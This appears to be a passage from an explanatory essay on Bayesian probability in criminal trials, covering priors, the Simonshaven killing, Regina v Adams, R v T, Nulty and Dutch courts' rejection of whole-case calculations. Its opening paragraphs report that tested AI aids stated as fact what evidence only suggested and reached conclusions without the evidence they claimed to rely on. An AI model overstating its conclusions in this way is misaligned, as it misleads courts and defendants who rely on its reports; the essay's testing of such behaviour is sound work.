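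Gemini 3.8 Flash found the right cause in 84% of these cases. It also gave a cause for 17 of the 41 cases that officials had left undetermined. GPT-6 Sol judged that 91% of Gemini's answers stated as fact something the evidence only suggested, while Claude Sonnet 5 judged that 55% of the same answers did. The exact rate is uncertain, but a lawyer should expect such a system to sound confident even when the file contains little evidence.

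Bi and colleagues also removed the evidence that a conclusion rested on, and compared the result with removing the same number of other items. Gemini closed 93% of cases without the crucial evidence and 100% in the comparison. The drop was much larger for GPT-6 Sol, from 83% to 35%, although the test favoured it because the removed items were the ones it had cited itself. Overstatement is evidently not a fixed feature of language models. Bi and colleagues reduced it in a small model by training it on investigations that included open cases, but that model then closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. When it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only about a third of the time.

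Some agencies in their data nearly always find a cause and others seldom do, so a rule based only on the agency's name scored 83 out of 100 on the decision to close, while Gemini scored 79. A legal test would have the same problem, because in a country where courts convict most defendants, a system could predict verdicts well without reading the evidence.

A court can run the removal test on its own AI aid by deleting the main exhibit from a copy of the file and asking the same question again. If the conclusion stays the same, either the exhibit did not support it or the system did not use the exhibit. In a Bayesian network, the user removes evidence by unmarking one statement. Neither version of the test would have found the incidents that the hospital in The Hague left off its list.

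## Starting probabilities and other numbers without data

Even when all the relevant evidence reaches the court, Bayes's rule needs a prior probability, which no laboratory can measure. In the invented assault case, the blood match had a likelihood ratio of about 82 for the claim that the defendant did it. With a prior of 1 in 100, the posterior was 45%. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, the same match gives about 0.8%.

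In *The opportunity prior*, Fenton, Lagnado and colleagues (2017) call disagreement over the prior probability one of the greatest obstacles to probabilistic reasoning in legal argument. They note that even strong supporters of Bayesian methods prefer to leave the prior out and discuss only likelihood ratios. An expert witness can do that, but the fact-finder needs a prior.

### What the presumption of innocence implies

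The law requires fact-finders to presume that the defendant is innocent, but it doesn't give that presumption a number. A prior of zero would be the most literal reading, but it would make trials pointless, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Even odds, which can look neutral, would give the defendant a 50% probability of guilt before anyone has testified. In the assault case, the match would then raise that probability to 99%.

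The conviction rate among people who stand trial is another candidate for the starting probability. But a fact-finder who starts from that rate, say 90%, and then hears the evidence counts much of it twice, because prosecutors already relied on the evidence when they brought charges.

Fenton, Neil and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks*, offer one reading of the presumption of innocence: before any evidence is considered, the defendant is only as likely to be guilty as anyone else who could have committed the crime. The prior is then one divided by the number of people who had the opportunity. The objection is that somebody must decide whether to count the people in the street, the town or the country, and each choice gives a different prior.

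*The Opportunity Prior* offers a rule for drawing that boundary. The analyst marks out the place and time within which the crime certainly happened, then extends them just far enough to include the closest place and time at which the suspect was certainly present. If $n$ people were inside the extended area and period, each has a prior of $1/n$.

Suppose someone stabs a man in a station underpass between 10.00 and 10.10, and a ticket gate recorded the defendant entering the station at 9.55. If 400 people were in the station between 9.55 and 10.10, the prior is 1 in 400. If instead the closest certain record of the defendant is a cash withdrawal across town two hours earlier, the extended area covers much of the town, and the prior might be 1 in 50,000.

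This is less arbitrary than picking a town or a country, but it has drawbacks. The prior already uses the ticket record, so nobody may use that record again as evidence. A man who truthfully tells the police that he was in the next street may get a higher prior than one who says nothing. The method also assumes that one person committed a crime against one other person, so it could not have supplied a prior in the trials of Sally Clark or Lucia de Berk, where the main question was whether there had been any crime.

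Dahlman and Kolflaath (2024), in *Presumed Prior, Contextual Prior, and Bizarre Consequences*, defend a simpler rule, in which the law sets the same prior for every criminal case. They argue that if each fact-finder chooses the relevant area, two defendants facing the same evidence may get different verdicts only because one judge considered the neighbourhood and another the city. They concede that a fixed prior ignores what the fact-finder knows about the world, but think it is the least bad option.

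Their paper answers an objection from the mathematician Ronald Meester and the lawyer Lonneke Stevens. Suppose the only evidence is a partial DNA profile with a likelihood ratio of 2,000, and the suspect was at home alone. With a fixed prior of 1%, the probability of guilt is about 95%. But about 8,500 people in the Netherlands share the profile, and many of them have no alibi either. A court could convict any of them by the same reasoning, and their probabilities of guilt add up to far more than 100%.

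Dahlman and Kolflaath reply that a prior taken from the national population can also produce probabilities that add up to more than 100%. They raise the likelihood ratio to 350 million, which gives a Dutch defendant with a prior of 1 in 17 million a posterior probability of about 95%. Europe probably contains one other person with the profile, and in his own trial, a prior of 1 in 740 million would give him a posterior of 32%. The two posteriors add up to 127%. Dahlman and Kolflaath conclude that nobody should add probabilities from separate trials, because the presumption of innocence protects only the person on trial.

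That solves the problem with the sum, but not the rest of the objection. If a partial profile is the only evidence, about 1 in 8,500 of the matching people is guilty, so a figure of 95% no longer reflects how often such verdicts would be right. A fixed prior makes more sense as a rule of equal treatment than as a degree of belief, but if it is treated as such a rule, the conviction threshold would need a new justification. Dahlman and Kolflaath mention the option of dropping the prior and setting a threshold for the combined strength of the evidence instead.

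### Which group to count

Using data to set a number raises the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the data do not show which group to use. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) gives the example of a district where local residents commit 80% of the burglaries. A judge must still decide whether that figure applies to a suspect whom the police caught at a train station.

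Suppose, using invented numbers, that the district has 5,000 residents and that a million outsiders could have reached it. Residents commit 80% of the burglaries, and each burglary has one culprit. A resident's prior is then 0.8/5,000, or 1 in 6,250, and an outsider's is 0.2/1,000,000, or 1 in 5 million. A suspect who rents a room there three nights a week could be counted as either. Counting him as a resident makes his prior odds about 800 times higher, and few items of evidence in an ordinary burglary trial change the odds that much.

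The same problem arose in the dispute over Sally Clark. Sesardic complained that statisticians had compared the cot-death rate in low-risk families with the murder rate in all families.

DNA cases raise the same problem. In 2008 a search of 338,000 profiles identified John Puckett as the only man in the database who matched traces from a woman raped in 1972. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an expert estimated that 1 in 1.1 million Caucasian men had the profile, a figure that already depends on the choice of group. The defence's expert, Bicka Barlow, multiplied this frequency by the size of the database and got about 1 in 3.

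Barlow was right that the case was thin, but the multiplication wrongly treats the match as the weak part. The search also ruled out everyone else in the database, which makes the match slightly stronger evidence against Puckett. The case was weak because little else pointed to him, and the starting probability should reflect that. Suppose 1.5 million men, including everyone in the database, could have left the traces. About 1.16 million of them remain untested, and we would expect about one of those to match, so the probability that Puckett left the traces is about 49%. With a pool of 5 million men, it is about 19%.

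### The killing near Simonshaven

One real case involves several of these difficulties at once. In 2011 a woman died violently in a quiet recreational area near Simonshaven, a village close to Rotterdam, while she was out with her husband. Researchers call the couple Jenny and Ed Lourens, which are pseudonyms. The two had separated a few months earlier, and Jenny was seeing other men.

Ed told the police that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find Jenny dead beside him. After he became a suspect, he stayed silent. The police had found him shaking and spattered with blood, with a wound on his forehead. Jenny had far worse injuries, including V-shaped wounds that suggested blows from a gun. There was gunshot residue on her skull and on Ed's hands and trousers, and he had threatened and hurt her before. In November 2012 the court in Rotterdam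 convicted him of manslaughter.

Then the police linked another man, whom the researchers call Perry Sultan, to the area. He had killed three women there. At his house the police found a map marked with crosses, one of them near the place where Jenny died, and they found a pit at that spot. An accomplice said that Sultan hid in such pits. But his DNA was not on Jenny or the cartridges, the metal pipe he used in other attacks did not fit her wounds, and he did not look like the bulky white man Ed had described. One cartridge carried the DNA of an unknown person. In February 2015 the appeal court in The Hague convicted Ed again.

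The journal *Topics in Cognitive Science* published six analyses of this case. Prakken, Bex and Mackor explain in *Editors' Review and Introduction* that the aim was to compare methods, not to discover the truth, since the analysts never had the complete file. Three of the analyses directly address the problem of numbers without data.

Dahlman (2020), in *De-Biasing Legal Fact-Finders with Bayesian Thinking*, multiplied a chain of likelihood ratios. Where two pieces of evidence were dependent, he either estimated the second ratio given the first piece or gave both pieces a single ratio as a bundle. He judged one such bundle five times more likely if Ed was guilty than if he was innocent. The result fell short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Dahlman also thought that the courts had considered too few explanations, treated dependent evidence as independent, and neglected how probable the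 evidence would be if Ed was innocent.

Fenton and colleagues built a Bayesian network at a 2016 workshop in Cambridge, in about 24 hours of combined work. They used the number of people in the wood to set the starting probability that Ed killed her at about 1%, then added the evidence in stages.

| Evidence counted so far | Probability that Ed killed her |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| He had a motive and was physically capable | 21% |
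| Associates said he owned that type of gun, and a witness saw a car at a pump station where he could have thrown it away | 53% |
| The forensic evidence on the gun | 93% |
| A witness saw the couple making love at the car, but he said they were walking | 96% |
| The police found no man in the bushes, but handled the scene badly | 80% |
| The evidence about Sultan, and Ed's story | 46% |
| Sultan did not fit Ed's description | 74% |

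Fenton and colleagues took 95% as a possible threshold for conviction, so their network points to acquittal. But if only ten people were in the wood, the same network with the same evidence gives just over 95%. They later said that their own opportunity prior would probably have given fewer people than the network assumed. Similarly, Prakken and colleagues write that Dahlman, who helped devise the opportunity prior but did not use it here, might well have ended above his threshold if he had. In both analyses, the verdict may depend on how many people were in the wood, which nobody counted that day.

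Verheij (2019), in *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case With and Without Probabilities*, avoided such figures. His "case model" lists possible situations, each combining a hypothesis with evidence, and ranks them from more to less plausible. He used four hypotheses: Ed was guilty, Sultan was the robber, an unknown person was the robber, or something else happened. Each piece of evidence leaves a hypothesis as plausible as before, makes it less plausible or excludes it. A hypothesis counts as proved when every situation that still fits the evidence includes it.

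Verheij set out to reconstruct the appeal court's reasoning, so his model reaches the court's conclusion. Sultan's guilt becomes less probable given the pit, which was too wet for a long stay, the DNA, the pipe and the phone records. The mismatch with Ed's description then rules it out. The model rules out an unknown robber because further investigation found no concrete connection. Last, it rules out the possibility that something else happened, based on Ed's 40-minute delay in calling for help, his cigarette butts beside the body, the valuables left unstolen, and his silence.

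With Verheij's model, the analyst doesn't have to invent a 5 or a 0.9, but the model still implies probabilities. Verheij points out that it can be read as assigning 0% to an excluded hypothesis and 100% to a proved one. The same mismatch between Sultan and Ed's description that moved the network from 46% to 74% removes Sultan from Verheij's model completely. Verheij accepts that the remaining doubt becomes doubt about the model itself, and he leaves open where the ranking should come from.

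### "Why 5? Why not 25?"

In a commentary on the two analyses that used numbers, Meester agreed with Dahlman that the courts might have overrated the evidence, and he agreed that Bayesian thinking helps to expose such errors. But he objected to the figures. When Dahlman judged a bundle of evidence to be five times more likely if Ed was guilty, Meester asked, "Why 5? Why not 25? Why not 2?"

The choice of likelihood ratio matters more as the number of pieces of evidence grows. With six pieces of evidence and a prior probability of guilt of 1 in 100, a ratio of 2 for each piece gives a combined ratio of 64 and a 39% probability of guilt. A ratio of 5 for each piece gives a combined ratio of 15,625 and a probability over 99%. Most people would struggle to explain why a witness's remark should get a ratio of 5 rather than 2.

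Meester also objected to calling such a ratio an estimate. A DNA profile has a frequency in a population whether or not anyone has counted it, so more data bring an estimate closer to that frequency. A likelihood ratio, however, depends on what the person assigning it knows. With no relevant data, it is exactly 1. New data produce a new ratio rather than a better measurement of the old one, so an analyst who calls a ratio of 5 "approximate" has not explained what it approximates.

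He thought the network better in one respect, because its tables always define a consistent mathematical model. People who assign probabilities separately can contradict themselves. Meester's example is a probability of 0.2 for $A$, 0.8 for $A$ if $B$ is true, and 0.5 for $A$ if $B$ is false. No situation fits all three. By the rules of probability,

$$P(A)=0.8\times P(B)+0.5\times(1-P(B))$$

so $P(A)$ must lie between 0.5 and 0.8. Put less formally, someone holding these three beliefs knows that finding out about $B$ will raise the probability of $A$ whichever way it turns out, and so should have raised it already.

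Consistency is a weak test, however. In *Casing the Joint*, van Leeuwen and Hampson point out that probabilities that each seem reasonable can combine into a network with implications the modellers did not expect. Meester's main objection to networks was that two teams working separately on a case would produce very different ones. Dahlman's unpublished network of the Simonshaven case looked very different from the one by Fenton and colleagues.

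Fenton and colleagues had defended their network, which contains 99 separate numbers, with a sensitivity analysis. They changed the numbers one at a time and found that only seven could lift the probability of guilt above 95%, and only two above 99%. They called the model reasonably robust. Meester answered that this tests small changes to one network, not a different network, and that it encourages readers to think the truth lies close by. The test was also limited to changes that would turn an acquittal into a conviction. The probability of guilt can easily fall, and it drops to about 18% if the forensic evidence is not credible.

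### What the defenders answer

Dahlman answered that a Bayesian analysis models our reasoning about the world, not the world itself, and helps us avoid fallacies. Meester did not accept this, because we can learn nothing about anyone's reasoning from an unexplained value of 5.

Fenton and colleagues argue that a judge who convicts has already decided, without saying so, how far to trust each witness, and that a network turns those judgements into numbers an opponent can challenge. They also address the worry that different teams would disagree. The four of them first drafted networks separately, using the same standard idioms, and the drafts differed mainly in how much detail they included. That is some evidence that a shared method reduces disagreement, though four colleagues trained in one approach are an easier test than Dahlman's network.

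Bozza and colleagues go further and deny that the missing data are a defect. They were replying to Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, who had noted that criminal law seldom has reliable statistics for setting priors. On their view, frequencies are only one kind of information that may change a degree of belief, and a judge can find a number by comparison. For example, a probability of 10% means finding the hypothesis exactly as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones.

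Not everyone will accept that this covers ignorance. Meester describes a crash in which two people were in the car and nobody knows who was driving. An observer may have little belief that the first person was driving and equally little that the second was, but the two probabilities must add up to 100%. Prakken and colleagues also observe that a probability of 50% is a much stronger statement than "I don't know".

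Bozza and colleagues also defend the usual division of labour, in which the expert supplies the likelihood ratio and the court alone sets the prior. They add that the prior hardly matters if the evidence is strong enough, because starting odds of 1 to 2, 1 to 1,000 or 1 to 1,000,000 all lead to the same conclusion. For all three to reach a probability of 99%, the likelihood ratio must be at least about 99 million. Modern DNA profiling can produce ratios that high on the question of whose blood it is.

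Evidence about what somebody did is usually too weak to make the choice of starting odds unimportant. In the assault case, an innocent visit could explain the blood, so the likelihood ratio for guilt stays below 90 however good the laboratory is. With a ratio of 82, those three starting odds give probabilities of guilt of 98%, about 8% and less than 0.01%.

The division of labour is also not clean, because an expert who reports a ratio for an activity has assumed something about a disputed fact, which the court is supposed to decide. The ratio of 82, for example, is based on a 20% probability that the defendant had visited the victim the day before. If that probability is 5%, the ratio becomes 257, and if it is 50%, the ratio becomes 35.

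Weighing two models against each other, as Neil and colleagues do, does not help either. They acknowledge that their method gives little guidance on the models' prior probabilities, and that the fact-finder may believe neither side's version.

In his own casework, Meester uses Bayes's rule mainly to set out the logic of a case, and uses numbers only when they are both well founded and relevant. Hampson's *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* offers judges a similar approach, a checklist of questions that requires no probabilities. It covers errors such as ignoring the prior, transposing the conditional and treating dependent evidence as independent. Judges could use the checklist now, and although it would not help them choose between a prior of 1 in 100 and one of 1 in 10,000, it would alert them that they had to choose.

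### The starting point inside an AI aid

Meester could criticize Dahlman's 5 because Dahlman had written it down. An AI aid that reads a file and replies that the evidence points strongly to the defendant gives a critic no such number to dispute. Its answer depends on the evidence and whatever it assumed beforehand, but the reader sees only the result.

A reader can sometimes work backwards from a reported probability to the prior. Suppose an AI aid reports a 95% probability that the defendant in the assault case did it. Dividing odds of 19 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 82 gives prior odds of about 0.23, or a prior probability of about 19%. That amounts to assuming that only about five people could have done it, and a lawyer could reasonably ask who the other four were.

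A system trained on past judgments could also end up using the conviction rate as its prior without anyone having chosen it. In a country where most trials end in conviction, it would then start with a high probability that each defendant is guilty.

Working backwards assumes that the system's probabilities are consistent with one another, and Meester's three numbers illustrate one way to check this. In the assault case, the probability of guilt given the match is 15% if the defendant had visited and 90% if he had not, so the overall probability must lie between the two. If an AI aid answered the separate questions with 15% and 90% and the overall question with 95%, it would contradict itself, and a judge could notice this without knowing the right answer.

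The check is worth running, because the models that Filbry and colleagues tested often contradicted themselves when related questions came in separate chats.

Asking the same question again is a weaker check, because a system can make the same mistake every time, as GPT-5.5 did with the medical trials of Krishna and colleagues. Repetition is still worth doing because it can reveal answers that vary by chance. If ten runs on the same file give probabilities of guilt between 40% and 90%, no single run deserves much weight.

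A stricter test is to make changes that should not affect the answer, and models have often failed it. In experiments by Liu, Dettki, Zhang and their colleagues, some models' answers moved when a text was split into more records, irrelevant sentences were added or a report was repeated. These experiments used small models, abstract problems or invented scenarios rather than trial files, so they do not show how far a verdict would move. But they do show that a file's layout and wording can influence a model's answer as if they were evidence. This is a worse problem than Dahlman's 5, because nobody can ask why the layout got the weight it did.

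The prior is easier to test. A court could give the AI aid the assault file twice, once stating that 100 people had the opportunity and once stating 10,000, and ask each time for the probability that the defendant did it. With the figures in the network, the answers should be about 45% and 0.8%. If both answers are 90%, the system has not used the prior. A court could do the same with the Simonshaven file by changing the number of people in the wood.

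## Why courts have refused whole-case calculations

In the Simonshaven network, the verdict could depend on a guess about how many people were in a wood. Since the 1990s, lawyers and experts have asked English and Dutch courts to accept calculations with similar inputs, and the courts have nearly always refused. Only some of their reasons are strong. The rulings are also narrower than many people think, because headlines described decisions about one jury form or one kind of trace as bans on Bayes's rule.

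### Jurors with calculators

An English rape victim described her attacker as a man in his twenties. DNA from the crime matched Denis Adams, who was 37. The victim did not pick him out at an identity parade, thought he looked about 40, and said in court that he did not resemble her attacker. His girlfriend said he had spent the night of the attack with her. Only the DNA linked him to the crime. The prosecution put the likelihood ratio of the match at 200 million, while the defence said it might be as low as 2 million. Adams also had a half-brother in his twenties, whose DNA nobody tested, and a half-brother is far more likely than a stranger to share a profile.

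At the trial in January 1995, the defence feared that the DNA figure would overwhelm all the evidence in Adams's favour, so it called the statistician Peter Donnelly to show the jurors how Bayes's rule combines a DNA match with other evidence. Donnelly suggested values for probabilities that nobody could measure, such as the chances that Adams would produce an alibi witness if he was guilty and if he was innocent. The starting odds reflected roughly how many men were in the area at the time. According to the statistician David Balding, writing in Times Higher Education, the defence arrived at final odds of guilt as low as 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

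If that result used the defence's DNA figure of 2 million, the other inputs amount to odds of guilt of about 1 to 670,000 before the DNA. With the prosecution's figure of 200 million, the same inputs would give odds of 300 to 1, or a probability of 99.7%. The alibi and the failed identification could therefore leave serious doubt or almost none, depending on which DNA figure was right. A juror seems unlikely to be able to work that out by common sense.

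In *Regina v Adams* (1996), the Court of Appeal overturned Adams's conviction because the trial judge had explained the method badly and had not told jurors what to do if they preferred not to use it. The court also criticised the method itself, saying that jurors should apply their "individual common sense and knowledge of the world". It pointed out that jurors who broadly agreed about a piece of evidence might still choose different figures for it, and could settle the difference only by taking an average that reflected nobody's view.

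Suppose two jurors agree that the failed identification helps the defence, but one gives it a likelihood ratio of 1/2 and the other 1/20. If the rest of the evidence gives odds of guilt of 30 to 1, the first juror reaches a 94% probability of guilt and the second 60%. Averaging their ratios gives 89%, while averaging their final probabilities gives 77%. But jurors who use no numbers also disagree about how much a failed identification matters. English jurors have to agree on a verdict but not on the weight of each item, so each could do the calculation separately.

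The retrial took roughly that approach. Neither side had argued in the first appeal whether the evidence was admissible, and the court had said that its remarks did not settle the point. The new trial judge heard argument and let the defence explain Bayes's rule again. In consultation with the prosecution, the defence gave jurors a form for entering their own probabilities and calculators to combine them. Two of the questions were how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like her attacker if he was the attacker, and how likely she would be to say it if he was not. The court therefore let the jury calculate a whole case, and the jury convicted Adams again.

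Adams appealed again and lost. According to the summary in LCCSA's *R v Denis Adams (No.2)* (1997), complex theorems should stay out of straightforward rape cases because they confuse jurors and distract them from their task. The ruling concerns what a jury should hear, and *Forensic Science Evidence in Question*, by Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues (2011), stresses that it left experts free to use likelihood ratios in forming their own opinions.

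The court could have made a better argument than the one about averages. The DNA figure came from population data, while the figures for the alibi were not based on any data, and the formula multiplies them as if they were the same kind of thing. A juror who cannot follow the multiplication has to either trust the expert or ignore him, and either way she is not weighing the evidence herself. Balding's answer is that jurors have to weigh the two kinds of evidence anyway, and he wrote that few critics can offer a good alternative.

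Three months after the first Adams ruling, the same court suggested a partial alternative in *Doheny*, which was to tell jurors roughly how many other men would match. On the defence's figure of 1 in 2 million, about 15 males in the United Kingdom would share Adams's profile, and a juror could reasonably ask whether Adams, who had an alibi, was the right one. On the prosecution's figure there would probably be no other match, so this approach does not settle the dispute about the DNA either.

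### A shoe print and a database

*R v T* (2010) is the usual authority for the view that calculations need good data, though it concerned a trace and not a whole case. A jury had convicted T of murder partly because marks at the scene matched his Nike trainers. Redmayne and colleagues explain that the expert, from the Forensic Science Service, had multiplied four likelihood ratios. In a database of shoes that had passed through the service's laboratories, 20% had the same sole pattern, which gave a ratio of 1/0.2 = 5. He assumed that half of such shoes would show similar wear, which gave a ratio of 2. The ratios for size and damage together came to about 10, so the combined ratio was about 100.

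The jury did not hear this calculation. The expert's report instead used the words "moderate support", the service's term for any ratio between 10 and 100. Under cross-examination, he gave different figures. He said Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole between 1996 and 2006, about 3% of them in T's size, while people in the United Kingdom had bought about 300 million pairs of sports shoes in seven years. The periods differ, but on those numbers only about 1 sports shoe in 380 had the pattern, which would make the ratio for the pattern alone about 380 instead of 5.

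The Court of Appeal allowed T's appeal. The court was right to object that the expert had not disclosed how he reached his conclusion, since nobody could challenge a calculation they didn't know about. It also held that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios at all, because the data were too poor. The database held 8,122 shoes, while people buy some 42 million pairs a year. The court said experts should use such ratios only for DNA "and possibly other areas" with a firm statistical base.

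Redmayne and colleagues reply that the size of the database did not matter. If 20% of a random sample of 8,122 shoes have a pattern, the margin of error is less than one percentage point. The sample does need to represent the right shoes. Suspects' shoes may be a better comparison than national sales, because the shoes that leave marks at crime scenes are not the ones the public buys most. Using suspects' shoes was also fairer to T, because it made the match look much weaker.

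The court's preferred wording was that T's shoes "could have made" the marks. This is true of every shoe with that sole, but jurors may take it to mean "probably did", since they will wonder why else the prosecution mentioned it. *Evidence evaluation* (2011), a response in the journal *Science & Justice*, expressed forensic scientists' worry that laboratories would read the ruling as a rejection of logical reasoning about evidence. The decision strictly binds only on footwear, but the same court cited *R v T* in support three years later, when it allowed DNA opinions without match probabilities in *R v Dlugosz*.

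According to a summary of the judgment, *T, Regina v*, an examiner who says more than that a shoe "could have made" a mark must say that the view is subjective, and must not call it "scientific". In *R v South* (2011), the court then let an expert who avoided that word express the strength of shoe-mark evidence in phrases that stood in for a likelihood ratio. *Going South with Shoeprint Testimony* (2012) points out that an expert may even say how probable it is that a shoe left the mark, provided that the opinion comes from personal experience and not from systematically collected data. This is odd, because an expert's memory of past cases is also data, and nobody else can inspect it.

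Even so, the demand for data is a serious problem for whole-case networks. Footwear examiners had thousands of shoes to count, but the Simonshaven network needed 99 numbers, and for most of them nobody had counted anything. Redmayne and colleagues ask whether data are good enough for the conclusion an expert draws from them. Rough data may be enough for a modest conclusion such as "moderate support", but a probability of guilt that has to exceed 95% needs much better data.

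### A fire, a shipwreck and a percentage

In April 2005 a fire broke out at a recycling centre near Milton Keynes, about half an hour after the electrical engineer Michael Nulty had finished work there alone. The council sued, and Nulty died before the trial. The judge ruled out arson by an intruder, which left two possible causes. Either Nulty had dropped a cigarette end, or a disused cable left live had sparked.

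Neither explanation seemed likely on its own. Nulty had been a part-time firefighter and knew that the building was full of paper and that smoking was banned there. But for the cable to have started the fire, a rat had to gnaw through tough insulation, somebody had to push the bare section against metal during a power cut, and the cable had to stay live for half an hour after the power returned. The judge found this very much less likely than the cigarette explanation and held that the cigarette had caused the fire.

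In *Nulty & Ors v Milton Keynes Borough Council* (2013), the council's barrister argued on appeal that proof on the balance of probabilities means a probability above 50%, so a judge with a closed list of possible causes can assign each a probability and check whether any exceeds 50%. Lord Justice Toulson called this "intrinsically unsound". He wrote that a doctor may put a percentage on a smoker's future risk, but nobody can properly say that there is a 25% chance that something has happened, because either it has or it has not.

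The court still upheld the finding against Nulty, but it corrected one point of law. A judge who eliminates the alternatives may conclude that the remaining cause is the true one, though the law does not require that conclusion.

Toulson was right that a past event either happened or did not, but belief about it still comes in degrees. He relied on degrees of belief himself when he wrote that a court gives the answer it believes more likely to be right than wrong. Courts also hear calculations in paternity cases, although conception is as much a past event as a fire. Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and Daniel Berger, quoted in Science News' *Courts’ use of statistics should be put on trial*, say Bayes has had minimal effect on legal practice except in paternity cases.

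It also doesn't matter that both causes were unlikely, because the court had to compare one rare explanation with another, as in Sally Clark's case. Suppose, with invented figures, that a man working alone in such a building starts a fire with a cigarette on 1 afternoon in 10,000, and that a cable like this one starts a fire on 1 afternoon in a million. If a fire has broken out and nothing else could have caused it, the odds are 100 to 1 that the cigarette did. A commenter on Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* pointed out that the court's conclusion agreed with Bayes' theorem, which the court seemed to reject.

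There is a stronger argument in an older case that Toulson relied on. The ship *Popi M* sank in calm seas after water poured into her engine room. Her owners said that she had hit a submarine. The trial judge, Thomas Bingham, thought this extremely improbable, but he had rejected the insurers' specific theory of wear and tear, and he accepted the submarine as the best explanation left. The House of Lords overturned his decision in 1985. Lord Brandon said that a judge may eliminate explanations in the manner of Sherlock Holmes only when all the relevant facts are known, and here the wreck lay too deep for divers to inspect the hole. A judge may simply find that the party who had to prove the case has not done so. (Twelve years later, as Lord Chief Justice, Bingham presided over the second Adams appeal.)

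A network can represent that option if the modeller adds a statement for causes that nobody has identified. The owners lose if the submarine gets 30% and the unidentified causes get 70%, but they win if the figures are 60% and 40%. The evidence about the *Popi M* did not show which figures were right. A modeller who reported a range of 30% to 60% for the submarine would in effect be saying that the owners had not proved their case.

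### Five Dutch reports

By Meester's count, Dutch courts had received at least five reports by 2019 that applied Bayesian calculations to a whole case, and they dismissed them all. Henry Prakken, a professor of legal informatics, examines four of the judgments in *Rechters en Raadsheren over Bayes* (Prakken, 2020). The courts had appointed him to assess the reports in two of these cases. The climate physicist Frans Alkemade wrote the prosecution's reports, and Ton Derksen, the philosopher who had helped to clear Lucia de Berk, wrote the defence's.

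| Judgment | Report for | The court's reason for not using it |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, October 2015 (the reopened "Breda Six" case) | Prosecution | The method is too uncertain, in the present state of science, for a complex criminal case |
| Zeeland-West-Brabant, May 2016 | Defence | The final question of guilt does not lend itself to probability calculation |
| 's-Hertogenbosch, November 2016 (arson in Oosterland) | Prosecution | The objections in Prakken's report |
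| 's-Hertogenbosch, February 2018 | Defence | The inputs were arbitrary, and the starting points often wrong or impossible to follow |

None of these courts ruled out Bayesian reasoning at trial. The court in Zeeland-West-Brabant expressly left open the possibility that the method would help if used correctly.

The 2018 judgment gives the fullest reasons. Derksen had calculated a 98.3% probability that the defendant was innocent. The court objected that his method treated all the evidence as independent, that nobody could test his subjective priors, and that the numbers gave an appearance of objectivity. It also doubted whether degrees of belief have to obey the rules of probability.

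Prakken thinks these objections vary in strength. The independence objection applies to Derksen's simple multiplication but not to Bayesian networks, which can represent dependence. Philosophers disagree about degrees of belief, but they disagree just as much about every other theory of legal proof, so a court that required consensus could not reason by any method. Some subjective numbers are also less arbitrary than others. Statistics are usually the most objective source, followed by expert knowledge and then common sense, though even common sense is not purely arbitrary.

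The same court misread a DNA report it relied on in the same judgment. The expert had written that cells on the victim's neck could have come from the defendant, with a match probability below 1 in a billion. The court stated as fact that the defendant's DNA was there. With a figure that small, the error probably did no harm, but strictly it is the transposed conditional, which a little Bayesian training would have helped the judges avoid.

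Prakken finds the argument about expertise convincing. Bayes's rule guarantees only that the answer follows from the inputs, and people have to choose the hypotheses, select the evidence, judge what depends on what and estimate the probabilities. In the Breda Six case, Alkemade's estimates concerned the reliability of witnesses, traces of hair and blood, and the time of death. He was not an expert in any of these, so in Prakken's view his figures were no better than any intelligent person's. Dutch law also leaves general experience to the judge and expects experts to keep to their own field, which is a further problem for an analyst who offers only common sense.

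This argument also applies to a story about the crime or a chain of arguments, since each depends on what its author put into it. As far as Prakken knows, no expert has submitted a whole-case analysis of either kind, and he suggests that this is why courts have not rejected one. He still advises judges in complex cases to begin with competing stories and to use Bayes only on parts of the evidence, since most lawyers could not follow a full calculation.

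The law also limits what a judge may count as evidence, however good the estimates are. Stevens and Meester (2021) explain in *De verhouding tussen bewijs en overtuiging vanuit strafrechtelijk en Bayesiaans perspectief* that a Dutch judge must be convinced by evidence that the law allows and that bears on each part of the charge. A long record of bag-snatching may make a judge privately surer that the defendant snatched this bag, but she may have no lawful way to use it. Silence is not evidence in itself either, although she may mention it when explaining how she interprets other evidence. In the park case, Mortera and Thompson gave the suspect's silence a likelihood ratio of 3. A Dutch judge who multiplied the odds by 3 for this reason would be treating silence as evidence, which the law does not allow.

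### Whether proof is a probability at all

In his 1971 article *Trial by Mathematics*, Tribe objected to more than inaccurate numbers. He feared that jurors would focus on what they could measure, such as the rarity of a palm print, and neglect what they could not, such as the chance that somebody had framed the defendant. He also argued that asking jurors for a prior would make them estimate the probability of guilt when they were supposed to presume innocence, and that a legal system that put a number on reasonable doubt would be announcing how many innocent people it was prepared to convict.

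The fear that numbers will crowd out other evidence is well founded, but in Adams's trial the danger came from the DNA figure, and the defence wanted to use Bayes's rule to counter it. Declining to put a number on reasonable doubt also does not reduce wrongful convictions. Tribe could accept that and still argue that openly tolerating a known rate of error changes what a conviction means. Whether it does is a question about the purpose of trials that calculation cannot answer.

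Courts also resist what lawyers call naked statistical evidence, meaning a general frequency with nothing to connect it to the particular defendant. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a bus forced a woman's car off its course at night in Massachusetts. She could show little more than that the defendant was the only company licensed to run buses along that street. The court held that favourable odds were not enough. Tribe sharpened the problem by imagining a company that owns four-fifths of the blue buses in town. If a blue bus hits someone and there is no other evidence, the probability that the company owns it is 80%, well above the civil standard, but most people feel that the company should not have to pay.

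One explanation is that the company's share of the buses would be the same whichever bus had hit her. In Bayes's rule, that share gives starting odds of 4 to 1, and no evidence from the accident changes them. A witness who read the company's name on the bus would probably have reported a different name if the bus had been someone else's. A DNA result also depends on who left the trace, which may be why courts accept convictions like Adams's, where a match was the only evidence against him.

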